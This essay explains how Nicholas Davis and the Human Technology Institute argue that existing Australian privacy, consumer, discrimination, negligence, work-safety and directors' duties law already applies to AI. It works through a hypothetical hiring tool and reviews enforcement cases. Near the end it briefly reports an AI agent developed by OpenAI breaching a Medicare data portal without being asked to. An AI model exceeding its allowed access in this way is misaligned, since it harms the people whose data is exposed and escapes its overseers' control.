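# Nicholas Davis on how existing Australian law already applies to AI

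## What Davis claims about existing law and AI

Nicholas Davis is Industry Professor of Emerging Technology at the University of Technology Sydney and co-director of its Human Technology Institute (HTI), which studies how companies and governments use new technology and advises them on it. He is a former commercial lawyer. From 2015 to 2019 he was Head of Society and Innovation at the World Economic Forum in Geneva, according to *Awareness to Action*, a 2025 HTI report on the institute's work with company boards.

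Since 2023 Davis has argued, nearly always with colleagues, that organisations using artificial intelligence in Australia already have legal duties that govern how they use it. These duties come from privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination, corporations, negligence and work safety law. But Davis and his colleagues have mostly said that these laws do not protect people well enough.

### Technology-neutral law

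The claim depends on how parliaments draft most statutes. Technology-neutral law regulates conduct or harm, whatever tool a person uses. A rule against misleading customers, for instance, applies whether a company misleads them by letter, by telephone or through a chatbot, so parliament does not need to amend it each time a new channel appears. AI-specific law, by contrast, names the technology or a particular use of it, such as facial recognition. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Discussion Paper, 'Safe and responsible AI in Australia' Submission*, describe Australian law as generally technology-neutral, like the law of all comparable countries, and conclude that legal obligations attach to AI in the same way as to other technologies.

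They also think neutral law is the better default. They argue that regulation should target the people and organisations responsible for a decision, because the same kind of software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Little can go wrong when a company uses AI-generated insights about consumer tastes to design a product, but an accused person may go to jail if a judge uses an AI-generated estimate of the risk of re-offending when deciding on bail. Dudley-Nicholson's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*, a news agency report of August 2025, adds a reason from outside HTI. It quotes Geoff Webb of Monash University as saying that whatever an AI system should not do, no system should do, and that a law for AI alone would set lawyers arguing over whether a product counts as AI.

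A drawback of neutrality is that a general rule gives a company little guidance on what it must do about a particular recruitment algorithm. Until a regulator or a court works that out, the company may reasonably be unsure, or may not notice that there is a question to settle.

### The policy timeline

Davis made his argument while the federal government was deciding whether to write AI-specific law. At the start of June 2023, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened a consultation with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. An interim response followed in January 2024. In September 2024, the government proposed a set of binding duties for high-risk AI, called mandatory guardrails. The Human Technology Institute lodged its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) on 4 October.

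After a productivity roundtable in August 2025, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, promised a gap analysis to find out whether existing legislation was enough or whether Australia needed "one overarching bill", as Dudley-Nicholson reported. The government answered on 2 December 2025 with its *National AI Plan* (2025), which left out the guardrails. The Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* called this a major reversal. According to the legal directory Legal 500, the government set up an Office of AI in July 2026 to develop mandatory Australian Standards for AI and put them into legislation.

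### The argument of August 2023

*Do we need a new law for AI?* states the claim most plainly. Edward Santow, Davis and Sophie Farthing wrote the article for The Conversation, and the University of Technology Sydney republished it on 14 August 2023. Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, directs HTI with Davis, and Farthing headed its policy lab.

The occasion was a change of tone. Ed Husic, then the federal minister responsible for technology policy, had said that he thought the era of self-regulation was over. In May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the US Congress that regulation of AI was essential. Santow and colleagues ask why an industry that used to treat law as a handbrake should now want more of it. They allow that the change of heart may be genuine, since technology companies know that their products can do harm. But they also see something else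 in the request, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology companies are asking governments to make laws for AI.
2. The request has an unstated premise: no laws apply to AI at present.
3. Australian law forbids deceptive and negligent behaviour whatever technology a person uses.
4. People who use AI can deceive, and they can be negligent.
5. So some law already applies to AI, and the unstated premise is "plain wrong".

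The article leaves the fourth step implicit, presumably because nobody would dispute it. It gives an example for the third. Someone who advises people on which health insurance policy to buy acts unlawfully by taking secret commissions or giving negligent advice, whether they use an abacus or the most sophisticated AI. The example works because the adviser wrongs the client by hiding a payment or taking too little care, and the choice of tool doesn't change either of those facts.

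The example refutes the claim that "no laws apply to AI", since one clear case is enough. But it is a convenient example, with an identifiable adviser, an identifiable client and a familiar kind of wrong, and some uses of AI have none of these. Davis had described such a use two months earlier, in a webinar that the Human Technology Institute (2023) published with a transcript. He described a shop that records the licence plate of every car entering its car park, matches the plates to store cards and keeps the data. The system works as intended and nobody is using it maliciously. Davis said that the question of whether the shop needs to do this at all "currently isn't really covered by our law".

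The second step is the doubtful one, because people can ask for new law without believing that there is none. Altman may have thought existing law was too weak. HTI itself wants new law, including a framework AI Act, and clearly does not think that AI is unregulated. The step needs more support than the article gives it as an account of what technology companies believe. It is more persuasive as an account of what other people conclude when they hear such calls. Davis made this version of the claim in the webinar, where he said that company leaders hear that AI needs regulation and assume that it has none.

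### What company leaders believed

Davis's evidence for this comes from *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, a study he published with lead author Lauren Solomon at the end of May 2023. Between late 2022 and early 2023, HTI surveyed 268 non-executive directors and senior executives of organisations that used AI or planned to. Interviews and workshops brought the number of participants to more than 300. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body, funded the work. The consulting and accounting firm KPMG, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian were advisory partners.

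Most of those surveyed said that they did not know where and how their organisations were using AI. Many mistakenly took the lack of AI-specific law to mean a regulatory "Wild West", and a board that believes this has no reason to ask whether its company is complying with the law. In the Human Technology Institute webinar, Davis said that many non-executive directors had come to see cybersecurity as part of their legal duties to the company, but had not thought of AI in the same way. He added that leaders poorly understood the AI in services they bought from other firms, and did not realise that those services could create legal obligations for them.

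The study can show that the belief existed among people running companies with an interest in AI, and what form it took, but not how common it was among Australian directors in general. HTI ran some of its workshops with KPMG's Board Leadership Centre, and people who give up time for a session on AI are probably better informed than their peers. Ignorance may therefore have been worse elsewhere, but that is a guess. The "Wild West" finding also seems to be based more on discussion than on a count, since Davis said the concern had crystallised in the interviews and workshops and gave no percentage for it. A study of this design could not show that public calls for regulation caused the belief, or that leaders who held it broke the law more often than others.

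The partners, KPMG and Gilbert + Tobin, sell advice to companies on such matters and benefit if boards believe they have legal duties to meet. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the survey, but it doesn't affect the legal claim, which anyone can check against the statutes.

### An order for reform

If existing law applies to AI but leaves some harms uncovered, a government has to decide where to start. The submission that Davis and colleagues sent to the government's consultation on 9 August 2023 sets out four steps:

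1. Identify how existing technology-neutral laws apply, or should apply, to the development and use of AI.
2. Fill any gaps, as a general rule, with technology-neutral law.
3. Where the problem is that the law is not working in practice, take it up directly with the regulators, courts and others who apply or enforce it.
4. Where neutral law is inadequate or otherwise inappropriate, write technology-specific law.

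Three cases show which step applies to which problem. Suppose most of the errors made by a company's hiring software disadvantage women. Davis said in the webinar that errors which fall on a group with a protected characteristic breach discrimination law, so the first step would identify a law that applies. If women still get no remedy, the problem is probably enforcement, which the third step addresses. Existing law does little about the car park, so under the second step parliament would tighten privacy law for everyone who gathers personal information, with or without AI. Facial recognition falls under the fourth step. Davis and colleagues compare it with nuclear technology because it raises distinct issues that neutral law cannot fully address, and HTI had already published a model law for it in September 2022.

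The main effect of the scheme is thus to put the burden of proof on whoever wants a law specifically about AI. The steps don't have to be completed in order. The same submission calls for facial recognition legislation immediately, without suggesting that the gaps should be filled first. The place of enforcement is not quite fixed either. It comes third in the list, but the submission's executive summary includes identifying barriers to enforcement in the first step, and the article published five days later calls inconsistent enforcement "a significant part of the problem".

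### Applying and sufficing

HTI says that existing law already applies to AI, but it has never meant that existing law is enough. When it launched a research project on AI regulation in March 2023, the Human Technology Institute (2023) announced that laws in Australia and around the world "have failed to keep pace" with AI. The August submission says that Australia lacks an effective, coherent regulatory framework for AI, and criticises government and industry for relying on ethical guidance instead of filling gaps in the law. The article rejects the idea that no law applies to AI, but it also calls for an updated privacy law and for protection at least as effective as Europe's.

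A law can apply even if it is inadequate and unenforced, just as a speed limit applies on a road even if it is too high and nobody patrols it. Joseph Longo, the chair of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, took much the same position at a Human Technology Institute symposium in January 2024. The institute later quoted him as saying of the suggestion that AI was a Wild West, "Nothing could be further from the truth." The title of his speech included the warning that current regulation around AI may not be sufficient.

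### Later statements

HTI continued to argue both that existing law applies to AI and that the law needs reform. Responding to the government's interim response in January 2024, the Human Technology Institute (2024) asked again for an overarching framework for AI together with technology-neutral reform. In May 2024 Davis led a public panel of regulators at a symposium that HTI held with ASIC. *ASIC x UTS*, the institute's account of the day, records the view that legislation had clear gaps, but that enforcing existing laws could address many of the harms. The institute's 2025 report, which names no individual author, repeats that there is no "AI wild west" and calls it dangerous to assume there is one. It also says that the leaders HTI met in workshops in late 2024 had come to understand the regulatory landscape better, though the institute is judging the results of its own programme.

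By December 2025 the government was making a similar claim, writing in the National AI Plan that existing Australian frameworks "can apply to AI and other emerging technologies" (quoted in the ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*). The government concluded from this that it did not need the guardrails, but that conclusion does not follow from the 2023 argument.

AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released* reports that Davis said the plan "uses all the right language", but warned that Australians could remain exposed to harm unless the government acted on reform. In the Human Technology Institute's *Australia's National AI Plan* (2025), he said that the challenge was now to move urgently from commitment to action, and singled out privacy. His claim about existing law had not changed since 2023, but he was then mostly telling company leaders that they had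 legal duties, and by the end of 2025 he was pressing the government to improve the laws those duties come from.

In his 2026 *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, said that many agencies already had strong frameworks for privacy, consumer protection and anti-discrimination, and gave this as a reason for not creating a single AI authority. He also quoted HTI's view that the plan's success would depend on how quickly the government fulfilled its commitments, and said that he agreed.

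## How each existing law applies when an organisation uses AI

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) gives the legal detail behind its claim in the fifth part of *The State of AI Governance in Australia* (2023), its study that surveyed company leaders. That part pairs harms that AI can cause with the laws an organisation may breach by causing them. HTI based its summary of these obligations on legal research by Gilbert + Tobin.

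HTI has since taken the same approach in guides written with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), the professional body for board members. AICD's *A Director’s Guide to AI Governance* (2026) traces harm to three sources. A system may fail, for example by performing worse for some groups than for others. People may use it to deceive or attack. Or they may use a working system without enough thought for whom it could hurt. The main pairings of harm and law are these:

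| What goes wrong | Law | Who owes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation mishandles personal information | Privacy Act 1988 | Federal agencies and most organisations with a turnover above $3 million |
| A business misleads people or sells a defective product | Australian Consumer Law | Businesses, including manufacturers and some importers |
| A system disadvantages people because of sex, race, age or disability | Federal and state anti-discrimination laws | Employers, service providers and others |
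| Carelessness causes foreseeable harm | Negligence | Anyone with a duty of care to the injured person |
| A system endangers people at work | Work health and safety laws | Whoever runs the business, and its officers |
| A board neglects a foreseeable risk to the company | Corporations Act 2001 | Directors and officers personally |

The table shows only which laws to check. Whether an organisation has broken a law depends on what that law requires a claimant or regulator to prove, and a single fault may breach several laws or none. The duties always fall on people and organisations. AICD notes that even an AI agent, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, is an IT system and not an employee or contractor, though Australian courts have not yet given specific guidance on liability for AI agents.

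HTI found that human resources was among the five most common uses of AI, so this example involves hiring. A hypothetical employer in Sydney with a turnover of $40 million receives 200 applications for a job, 100 from women and 100 from men. It screens them with a tool bought from a vendor in the United States. The tool scores each résumé and puts forward 30 men and 15 women, so it shortlists women at half the rate of men. A recruiter interviews those 45 people and never reads the other 155 applications.

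### Privacy

The Privacy Act applies when an organisation it covers handles personal information, which broadly means information about someone who can reasonably be identified. That includes using the information to train or test an AI system. It also includes what the system produces, even if the system has inferred something false. Six of the Act's thirteen Australian Privacy Principles matter most here:

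- **Principle 1** requires an organisation to manage personal information openly and to publish a privacy policy.
- **Principle 3** limits collection to what the organisation reasonably needs for its work. Sensitive information, such as health or ethnic origin, usually requires consent as well.
- **Principle 6** limits use and disclosure to the purpose of collection, unless the person consents, would reasonably expect a related use, or another exception applies.
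- **Principle 8** requires reasonable steps, before information goes to a recipient overseas, to ensure that the recipient will follow the principles.
- **Principle 10** requires reasonable steps to keep information accurate, up to date and complete, and to check that it is relevant before using it.
- **Principle 11** requires reasonable steps to secure information, and to destroy or de-identify it once the organisation no longer needs it.

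The employer owes these duties to all 200 applicants. If it discloses their résumés to the American vendor, section 16C of the Act generally makes the employer responsible for what the vendor does with them. Using the résumés to train the vendor's next model would be a new purpose that few applicants would expect. If the tool guesses ethnic origin from surnames, the employer has probably collected sensitive information without consent. The vendor owes the same duties if it carries on business in Australia and is large enough.

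An applicant who complains has to show that the employer departed from a privacy principle, but doesn't have to show that the ranking was unfair. The gap between women and men doesn't by itself prove a privacy breach, but it is a reason to ask whether the scores were accurate and relevant.

Two exemptions leave large gaps. Most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less fall outside the Act, although some, such as health service providers, are still covered. A small firm could therefore run the same résumés through the same tool and usually have none of these duties. The second exemption covers a private employer's handling of employee records where this relates directly to a current or former employment relationship. It does not extend to people who have only applied for a job, so the employer has more duties under the Act towards unsuccessful applicants than towards the person it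 hires.

Some organisations have further security duties. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires those responsible for specified assets to manage cyber risks and report incidents. The Cyber Security Act 2024 sets minimum standards for certain internet-connected products and requires some businesses to report ransomware payments. Both Acts are unlikely to be relevant to the employer's hiring round unless applicants' résumés are stolen.

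### Two privacy changes since 2023

Two of Parliament's late-2024 amendments to the Privacy Act change HTI's original mapping. The first created a statutory tort, which since June 2025 has let people sue over serious invasions of privacy. The claimant must show that the defendant intruded on their seclusion or misused information about them, that they could reasonably expect privacy, and that the invasion was serious and either intentional or reckless. The public interest in the claimant's privacy must also outweigh any competing public interest. The tort can apply to small businesses that the privacy principles don't cover. Ordinary screening of résumés that people submitted for that purpose would be unlikely to qualify, but a tool that secretly searched applicants' private messages might.

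The second change starts on 10 December 2026 and requires organisations to disclose certain automated decisions. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is the privacy regulator, and OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
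2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, for better or worse.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The employer probably meets all three. A human chose whom to hire, but the tool had already removed 155 people from consideration, and failing to make a decision counts as making one. It is less clear whether losing a chance at an interview affects a person's interests significantly enough. When the OAIC consulted on guidance in May 2026, its fictional borderline cases included a discriminatory targeted job advertisement and generative AI with human oversight, so the regulator evidently considered such cases arguable. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* adds that the duty covers decisions made after the start date even if the organisation collected the information earlier.

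If the duty applies, the employer's privacy policy must state what kinds of personal information the program uses, what kinds of decisions it makes alone, and what kinds it substantially helps to make. The employer does not have to tell any of the 155 people that software rejected them, and the policy would not reveal that women did half as well as men. OAIC confirms that the duty gives people no right to contest a decision. It contrasts the duty with a Western Australian law, in force from July 2026, that requires the bodies it regulates to notify people and let them ask for human intervention.

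### Consumer law

The Australian Consumer Law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. A claimant or regulator must prove that the conduct misled people or was likely to, but does not have to prove intent. One common risk is "AI-washing", where a business overstates what the AI in its product can do.

Section 31 separately forbids conduct liable to mislead people who are seeking employment, so it covers job applicants even though they aren't buying anything. If the employer's careers page promises that a person reads every application, the promise is false for 155 people. The employer may have its own claim against the vendor if the vendor advertised the tool as free of bias, but it would have to show that the advertising was misleading and that relying on it caused a loss.

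The other parts of the law help the applicants less. The prohibition on unconscionable conduct covers behaviour that offends good conscience in supplying or acquiring goods or services, which does not include hiring an employee. It could apply to a phone company that used AI to identify customers who did not understand a contract and then pressed them to sign. The consumer guarantees protect buyers by requiring goods to be of acceptable quality and services to be provided with due care and skill. A business generally counts as a consumer for purchases of up to $100,000, so the employer might invoke the guarantees against the vendor. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injury or certain property damage caused by a safety defect, which does not include a missed interview. If a foreign manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the importer can be liable instead.

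According to AICD, a 2025 Treasury review found that the Australian Consumer Law, together with other relevant laws, can broadly adapt to AI-enabled goods and services.

### Discrimination

The Sex Discrimination Act 1984 fits the example best. It prohibits an employer from discriminating in the arrangements it makes for deciding who to hire, and an employer can discriminate in two ways.

Direct discrimination means treating a woman less favourably than a man in similar circumstances because of her sex, or because of a characteristic that women generally have or that people generally attribute to them. The employer need not have intended harm. If the tool marks down résumés that mention a women's football club, an applicant has a reasonable argument that this is direct discrimination. But she has to link her own rejection to her sex, which is hard without knowing how the tool scores résumés.

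Indirect discrimination concerns a rule that applies equally to everybody. The applicant must identify a condition, requirement or practice that the employer imposed, and show that it disadvantages women or is likely to. The employer must then prove that it was reasonable. Relevant factors include how serious the disadvantage is, how easily the employer could have avoided it, and whether it is proportionate to the employer's aim.

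Requiring a high score from the tool is such a practice. Australian law sets no fixed ratio at which a disparity becomes unlawful, but 30 against 15 is useful evidence. If women and men had equal chances of selection, a gap this wide would arise by luck only once or twice in a hundred rounds. Whether the employer could justify the practice would then depend largely on what produced the gap. The employer would struggle if the tool rewarded an unbroken work history, which more men have, and the job did not call for one. It would have a better case if the scores reflected a licence that the work requires.

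The employer cannot avoid liability by blaming the vendor, because the employer made the score a condition of getting an interview. The vendor may also be liable if it caused or aided the unlawful act, though what it knew would matter.

Anti-discrimination law covers only the attributes that parliaments have listed. If the tool had favoured applicants from certain postcodes, the rejected applicants would have no claim unless postcode was a proxy for a listed attribute such as race. Breaches of this law are also the hardest in the table for a victim to notice, because each rejected woman sees only her own rejection, and only the employer or the vendor can count all 200.

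### Negligence

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm of a recognised kind that the failure caused. A hospital owes its patients a duty when it uses AI to read their scans, but nobody owes a duty to everyone whom a system affects in any way. The appendix to AICD's 2026 edition is therefore right to say only that organisations using AI may have a duty of care. The summary table in the same edition goes too far in stating that they "owe a duty of care to people affected by that use".

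The rejected applicants would probably fail in negligence. They lost a chance to earn money, and courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in limited circumstances, for instance where the claimant was especially vulnerable to the defendant's carelessness. Distress is not enough either, since the law generally requires a recognised psychiatric illness. Negligence is far more useful when an AI system physically injures someone.

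### Work health and safety

Work safety law places its main duty on whoever conducts a business or undertaking. They must ensure the health and safety of workers, including psychological health, so far as is reasonably practicable. Their work must also not endanger other people. What is reasonably practicable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the business knows or ought to know, and what precautions are available and what they cost. A regulator can prosecute over a risk before anyone is hurt. Most of the country uses the same model statute, while Victoria has its own act with similar duties.

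In July 2026, *Food Processing* reported new guidance from Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, that introducing or changing AI at work may create new safety risks or change existing ones (*WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*).

New South Wales has gone further by naming the technology. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The amendment makes clear that the main duty extends to the use of such systems. A new section 21A adds a duty to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way a system allocates work does not put a worker's health or safety at risk. The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version that the lower house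 passed, listed four risks that a business must consider:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance;
- excessive monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discriminatory practices or decisions.

*New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in the state Law Society's journal, LSJ, describes section 21A as Australia's first express statutory duty directed at digital work systems. The law firm Holding Redlich notes that a business stays responsible for safety risks even when an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work. The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines took effect that day. SafeWork NSW explains that the rest start by proclamation, after it publishes guidelines on a new inspection power. That power will let permit holders, who are typically union officials,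 require help to inspect a system when they suspect a breach.

None of this does much for the 155 people, because section 21A protects workers to whom a system allocates work, and an applicant has no work yet. It would protect the successful candidate if similar software later set their shifts. The Fair Work Act 2009 already gives the recruiters some protection, because the employer will often have to consult them under the applicable award or enterprise agreement if the tool is likely to have significant effects on their jobs.

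### Directors and the stepping stone route

The duties so far fall mainly on the organisation, but directors and officers also have personal duties under the *Corporations Act 2001*. Section 180 requires them to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in their position and in the company's circumstances. Section 181 requires them to act in good faith in the company's best interests and for a proper purpose.

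ASIC has said that the duty of care extends to AI. In a passage AICD quotes, ASIC says directors should be aware of AI use in their companies, how much they themselves rely on AI-generated information, and the reasonably foreseeable risks.

Section 180 also contains a defence, the business judgment rule. It protects a director who makes a decision in good faith and for a proper purpose, has no material personal interest in it, and rationally believes that it serves the company. The director must also have informed themselves about the subject to the extent they reasonably believe to be appropriate. The rule protects only decisions, so it does not cover a board that has never considered its use of AI.

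The best interests duty leaves boards more freedom than some directors think. AICD's *A Director's Introduction to AI* (2024) cites a legal opinion by the barristers Bret Walker and Gerald Ng. They concluded that directors may consider customers, employees and the wider community if they can rationally justify doing so by the company's long-term interests. The invented employer's board could therefore reject a cheaper screening tool because the tool treated women unfairly.

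A company's breach can lead to a director being liable through what lawyers call the stepping stone route. The first step is to show that the company broke the law, or was likely to. The second is to show that the director failed to take reasonable care to protect the company from the resulting harm, such as penalties, compensation or reputational damage. A company's breach therefore does not automatically put its directors in breach, but the Full Federal Court upheld a finding against two directors on this kind of reasoning in 2020.

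Suppose a manager tells the employer's board that the tool shortlists women at half the rate of men, and the board keeps using it without asking why. The company then loses a discrimination case. ASIC could argue that a reasonable director would have foreseen this and acted. That argument would fail if the board had asked for testing, received credible results that showed no gap, and stopped using the tool when one appeared. The company might still lose the discrimination case, because good intentions are no defence, but the directors would have taken reasonable care. The case against the directors would also be much stronger if the tool had screened every applicant for years, since one hiring round is a small matter for a company of this size.

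The rejected women could not bring this case themselves, because directors owe the section 180 duty to the company. ASIC usually enforces that duty, by seeking a financial penalty or a ban on managing companies. Work safety law gives officers their own duty of due diligence, so a regulator can prosecute them directly, without relying on section 180.

### The Director's Guides of 2024 and 2026

AICD and HTI published their first guides in 2024. Davis and AICD's chief executive, Mark Rigotti, signed the foreword to the main one, *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*. It mainly explained how boards should organise their oversight, under eight headings such as roles, skills and monitoring. For the law, it referred readers to the separate introduction, which covered privacy, cyber security, consumer protection, discrimination, the duty of care, work safety and intellectual property.

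The June 2026 edition brings the law into the main guide and adds the privacy tort, the disclosure duty for automated decisions, the New South Wales amendment and the Fair Work Act. It also covers climate reporting, since large companies may have to count emissions from the data centres that run their AI. A four-part operating model of strategy, structure, practices and enablers replaces the eight headings. The edition also adds material on AI agents and on whether investments in AI pay off, and advises directors not to let an AI summary replace their own reading of the board papers.

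The advice about future law changed most. In 2024 directors read that the government was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. In 2026 they read that Australia will have no standalone AI legislation, which AICD says "places an onus on organisations" to govern AI within existing frameworks. In the same guide, AICD concedes that "the legal and regulatory boundaries are still blurry" and that boards will have to use their own judgement.

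## Whether weak enforcement is the main problem

Organisations with legal duties over their use of AI may still harm people because nobody makes them comply. The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires of organisations that use AI and what regulators and courts make them do. In the article that the University of Technology Sydney republished in August 2023, Santow, Davis and Farthing call inconsistent enforcement "a significant part of the problem".

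That is weaker than calling weak enforcement the main problem, and Davis does not appear to have made the stronger claim since. The article also calls for courts, lawyers and the community sector, not just regulators, to "up their game", so a bigger budget for one agency would address only part of the problem.

### Kinds of gap

Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, their submission to the government, list several ways in which regulation can fall short:

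- No rule covers the conduct.
- A rule covers it, but the regulator lacks a power it needs, such as a power to obtain information about how an AI system works.
- An organisation uses AI lawfully and people suffer harm anyway.
- A breach harms many people, but the penalty is too small to deter anyone.

Only parliament can write a rule, grant a power or raise a maximum penalty, so more money for regulators would not close any of these gaps by itself. Money helps where the law and the regulator's powers are adequate but nobody brings the case, because it pays for investigators, lawyers and people who can read code.

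In practice the two kinds of remedy depend on each other. To test the Sydney employer's hiring tool, a regulator would need the scores of all 200 applicants. It might need technical staff to know what to ask for, but they would have little to examine if it had no power to demand the scores.

### What regulators and experts thought in 2024

In May 2024, HTI and ASIC held a symposium that included a roundtable of 40 people from regulation, industry, civil society, law and technology. Participants estimated that existing laws suitably covered 63% of AI harms, and that the other 37% needed major reform or new legislation. These figures summarise opinions, because nobody had counted the harms. If they are roughly right, more than a third of AI harms would still lack suitable legal coverage even if existing laws were perfectly enforced.

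The participants also ranked the barriers to dealing with AI harms. The top barrier was uncertainty about whether existing laws apply, followed by poor understanding of how existing duties apply. Regulators' lack of resources came fifth and their lack of expertise seventh, according to the Human Technology Institute.

This ranking is evidence against a simple version of the enforcement claim, but weaker evidence than it first seems. Courts remove legal uncertainty by deciding cases, and they can decide only the cases that people bring. When people bring few cases, the law stays uncertain, which makes each new case riskier to bring. Funding test cases could help with both problems, though slowly.

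On the public panel that Davis chaired, senior officials from four regulators said they needed more money and more technical staff. Their account of how enforcement works is better evidence that it is weak than their request for resources, which most agencies would make. Much of the regulators' work responds to individual complaints, but people often cannot tell that an AI system has violated their privacy, and some harms affect whole groups. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, had therefore begun looking for breaches itself, using methods such as mystery shopping. The panel also wanted community organisations to be funded to find test cases, possibly from higher penalties.

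### The cases

Regulators have applied existing law to algorithms and AI several times. The dates and penalties in the best-known cases are these:

| Case | Regulator acted | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivago | Sued in August 2018 | Court found a breach in January 2020 | $44.7 million, in April 2022 |
| Clearview AI | Opened investigation in July 2020 | Regulator found a breach in October 2021; tribunal affirmed it in May 2023 | None |
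| Bunnings | Opened investigation in July 2022 | Regulator found a breach in late 2024; tribunal partly overturned this in February 2026 | None |
| Kmart | Opened investigation in July 2022 | Regulator found a breach in September 2025 | None |
| Deepfake images | Sued in 2023 | Court imposed a penalty in September 2025 | $343,500 |

Trivago, a hotel price comparison website, told customers it would help them find the cheapest rate for a hotel, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued. As Davis and colleagues recount, the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled customers, who overpaid by $38 million. The ACCC won under the general rule against misleading conduct, without needing a law about algorithms.

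But the case took three years and eight months from filing to penalty, and it is doubtful whether the penalty was large enough. Customers paid the extra $38 million to the booking sites. Trivago gained from click fees, and admitted receiving about $58 million from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. It would have earned some of that money by ranking honestly, so the fees overstate what it gained from the breach. Even so, a penalty of this size might not deter a company that saw some chance of never being caught. Parliament has since raised the maximum for each breach of consumer law from $10 million to $50 million, or more where the company's gain or turnover justifies it.

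Clearview AI is an American company that built a facial recognition service from photographs of faces it gathered from the internet. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, found that it had collected Australians' biometric information without consent, and ordered it to stop and to destroy what it held. The rule was clear enough for a tribunal to affirm the finding. But in August 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that the OAIC would take no further action. She had decided against spending more resources on a company that regulators in other countries had also investigated.

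The OAIC could not fine Clearview and would have had to ask the Federal Court for a penalty. The enforcement problem was partly about money and partly about Clearview being overseas. The regulator had less difficulty with the Australian Federal Police, which it separately found had breached privacy law by using Clearview's service, because a deployer in Australia is much easier to reach than a developer abroad.

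The rulings on the hardware chain Bunnings and the discount department store Kmart raise a different difficulty. In June 2022, the consumer group CHOICE revealed that both were using facial recognition on shoppers. Bunnings had used it in more than 60 stores to identify people it associated with theft or violence, and Kmart had used it in 28 stores to detect refund fraud. The Privacy Commissioner found that both had collected sensitive information without consent and that no exception applied.

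Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the matter. The tribunal accepted that the company could scan faces without consent, given the crime and violence its staff faced, but agreed with the Commissioner that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning. The tribunal and the Commissioner thus read the same exception differently on much the same facts, more than three years after the investigation began. The investigations were slow, but a faster one would not have made the rule clearer, which supports HTI's view that facial recognition needs its own legislation.

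The Kmart decision also took more than three years, and the company had stopped using the system in July 2022. Such a ruling helps other retailers mainly by giving them guidance, and this guidance came late.

The law worked better in the deepfake case, where the defendant was an individual within the court's reach. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, successfully sued a man who had posted fake sexual images of prominent Australian women. The Online Safety Act forbids posting intimate images without consent and covers altered images, so it did not matter how he had made them.

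In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft, alleging that the company told about 2.7 million subscribers to its office software that they had to accept its AI assistant at a higher price or cancel, and did not mention a cheaper plan without the assistant. This is an ordinary consumer law allegation that would be much the same if the extra product had not used AI. It supports the claim that the law applies to companies selling AI, but provides little evidence about harm that an AI system itself causes.

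An incident in June 2026 is harder to address under existing law. An AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the federal government did not hear of it until September. Several Australian experts called for a prosecution. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

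Computer crimes usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which is difficult to prove if an AI agent did something nobody had asked for. A government review has since suggested an offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model, so the reviewers seem to have seen a gap in the criminal law as well as a shortage of prosecutors.

Enforcement was slow in most of these cases, but that was never the only problem. The cases are also a narrow sample, covering privacy, consumer protection and online safety but not discrimination, negligence, work safety or directors' duties. Breaches in those last four areas may be rarer, but discrimination is at least as likely to be missing because victims cannot detect it.

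### Capacity to enforce

Courts have made little use of the penalties in the Privacy Act. The OAIC gained the power to seek civil penalties in March 2014, but a court first imposed one in October 2025, when Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, had to pay $5.8 million over a data breach. The case did not involve AI, but a company deciding in 2023 whether to scan shoppers' faces could see that no court had ever imposed a civil penalty under the Act.

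ASIC is better placed, because financial firms need a licence from it and must answer its questions. ASIC's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) describes a review of 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, covering more than 600 AI models in use or development in December 2023. ASIC published the results later, in October 2024, and reported that nearly half of the licensees had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. Lacking such a policy does not in itself break the law, but these companies are among the most closely supervised in the country, and it would be surprising if unlicensed businesses did better.

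The OAIC has no comparable list of who uses AI. The disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026 may help, since it will put some automated decisions into public privacy policies, which investigators can read. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, warns company boards that a piecemeal regime "never feels urgent", because each measure looks narrow. If he is right, many companies will wait to respond until a regulator acts against another company.

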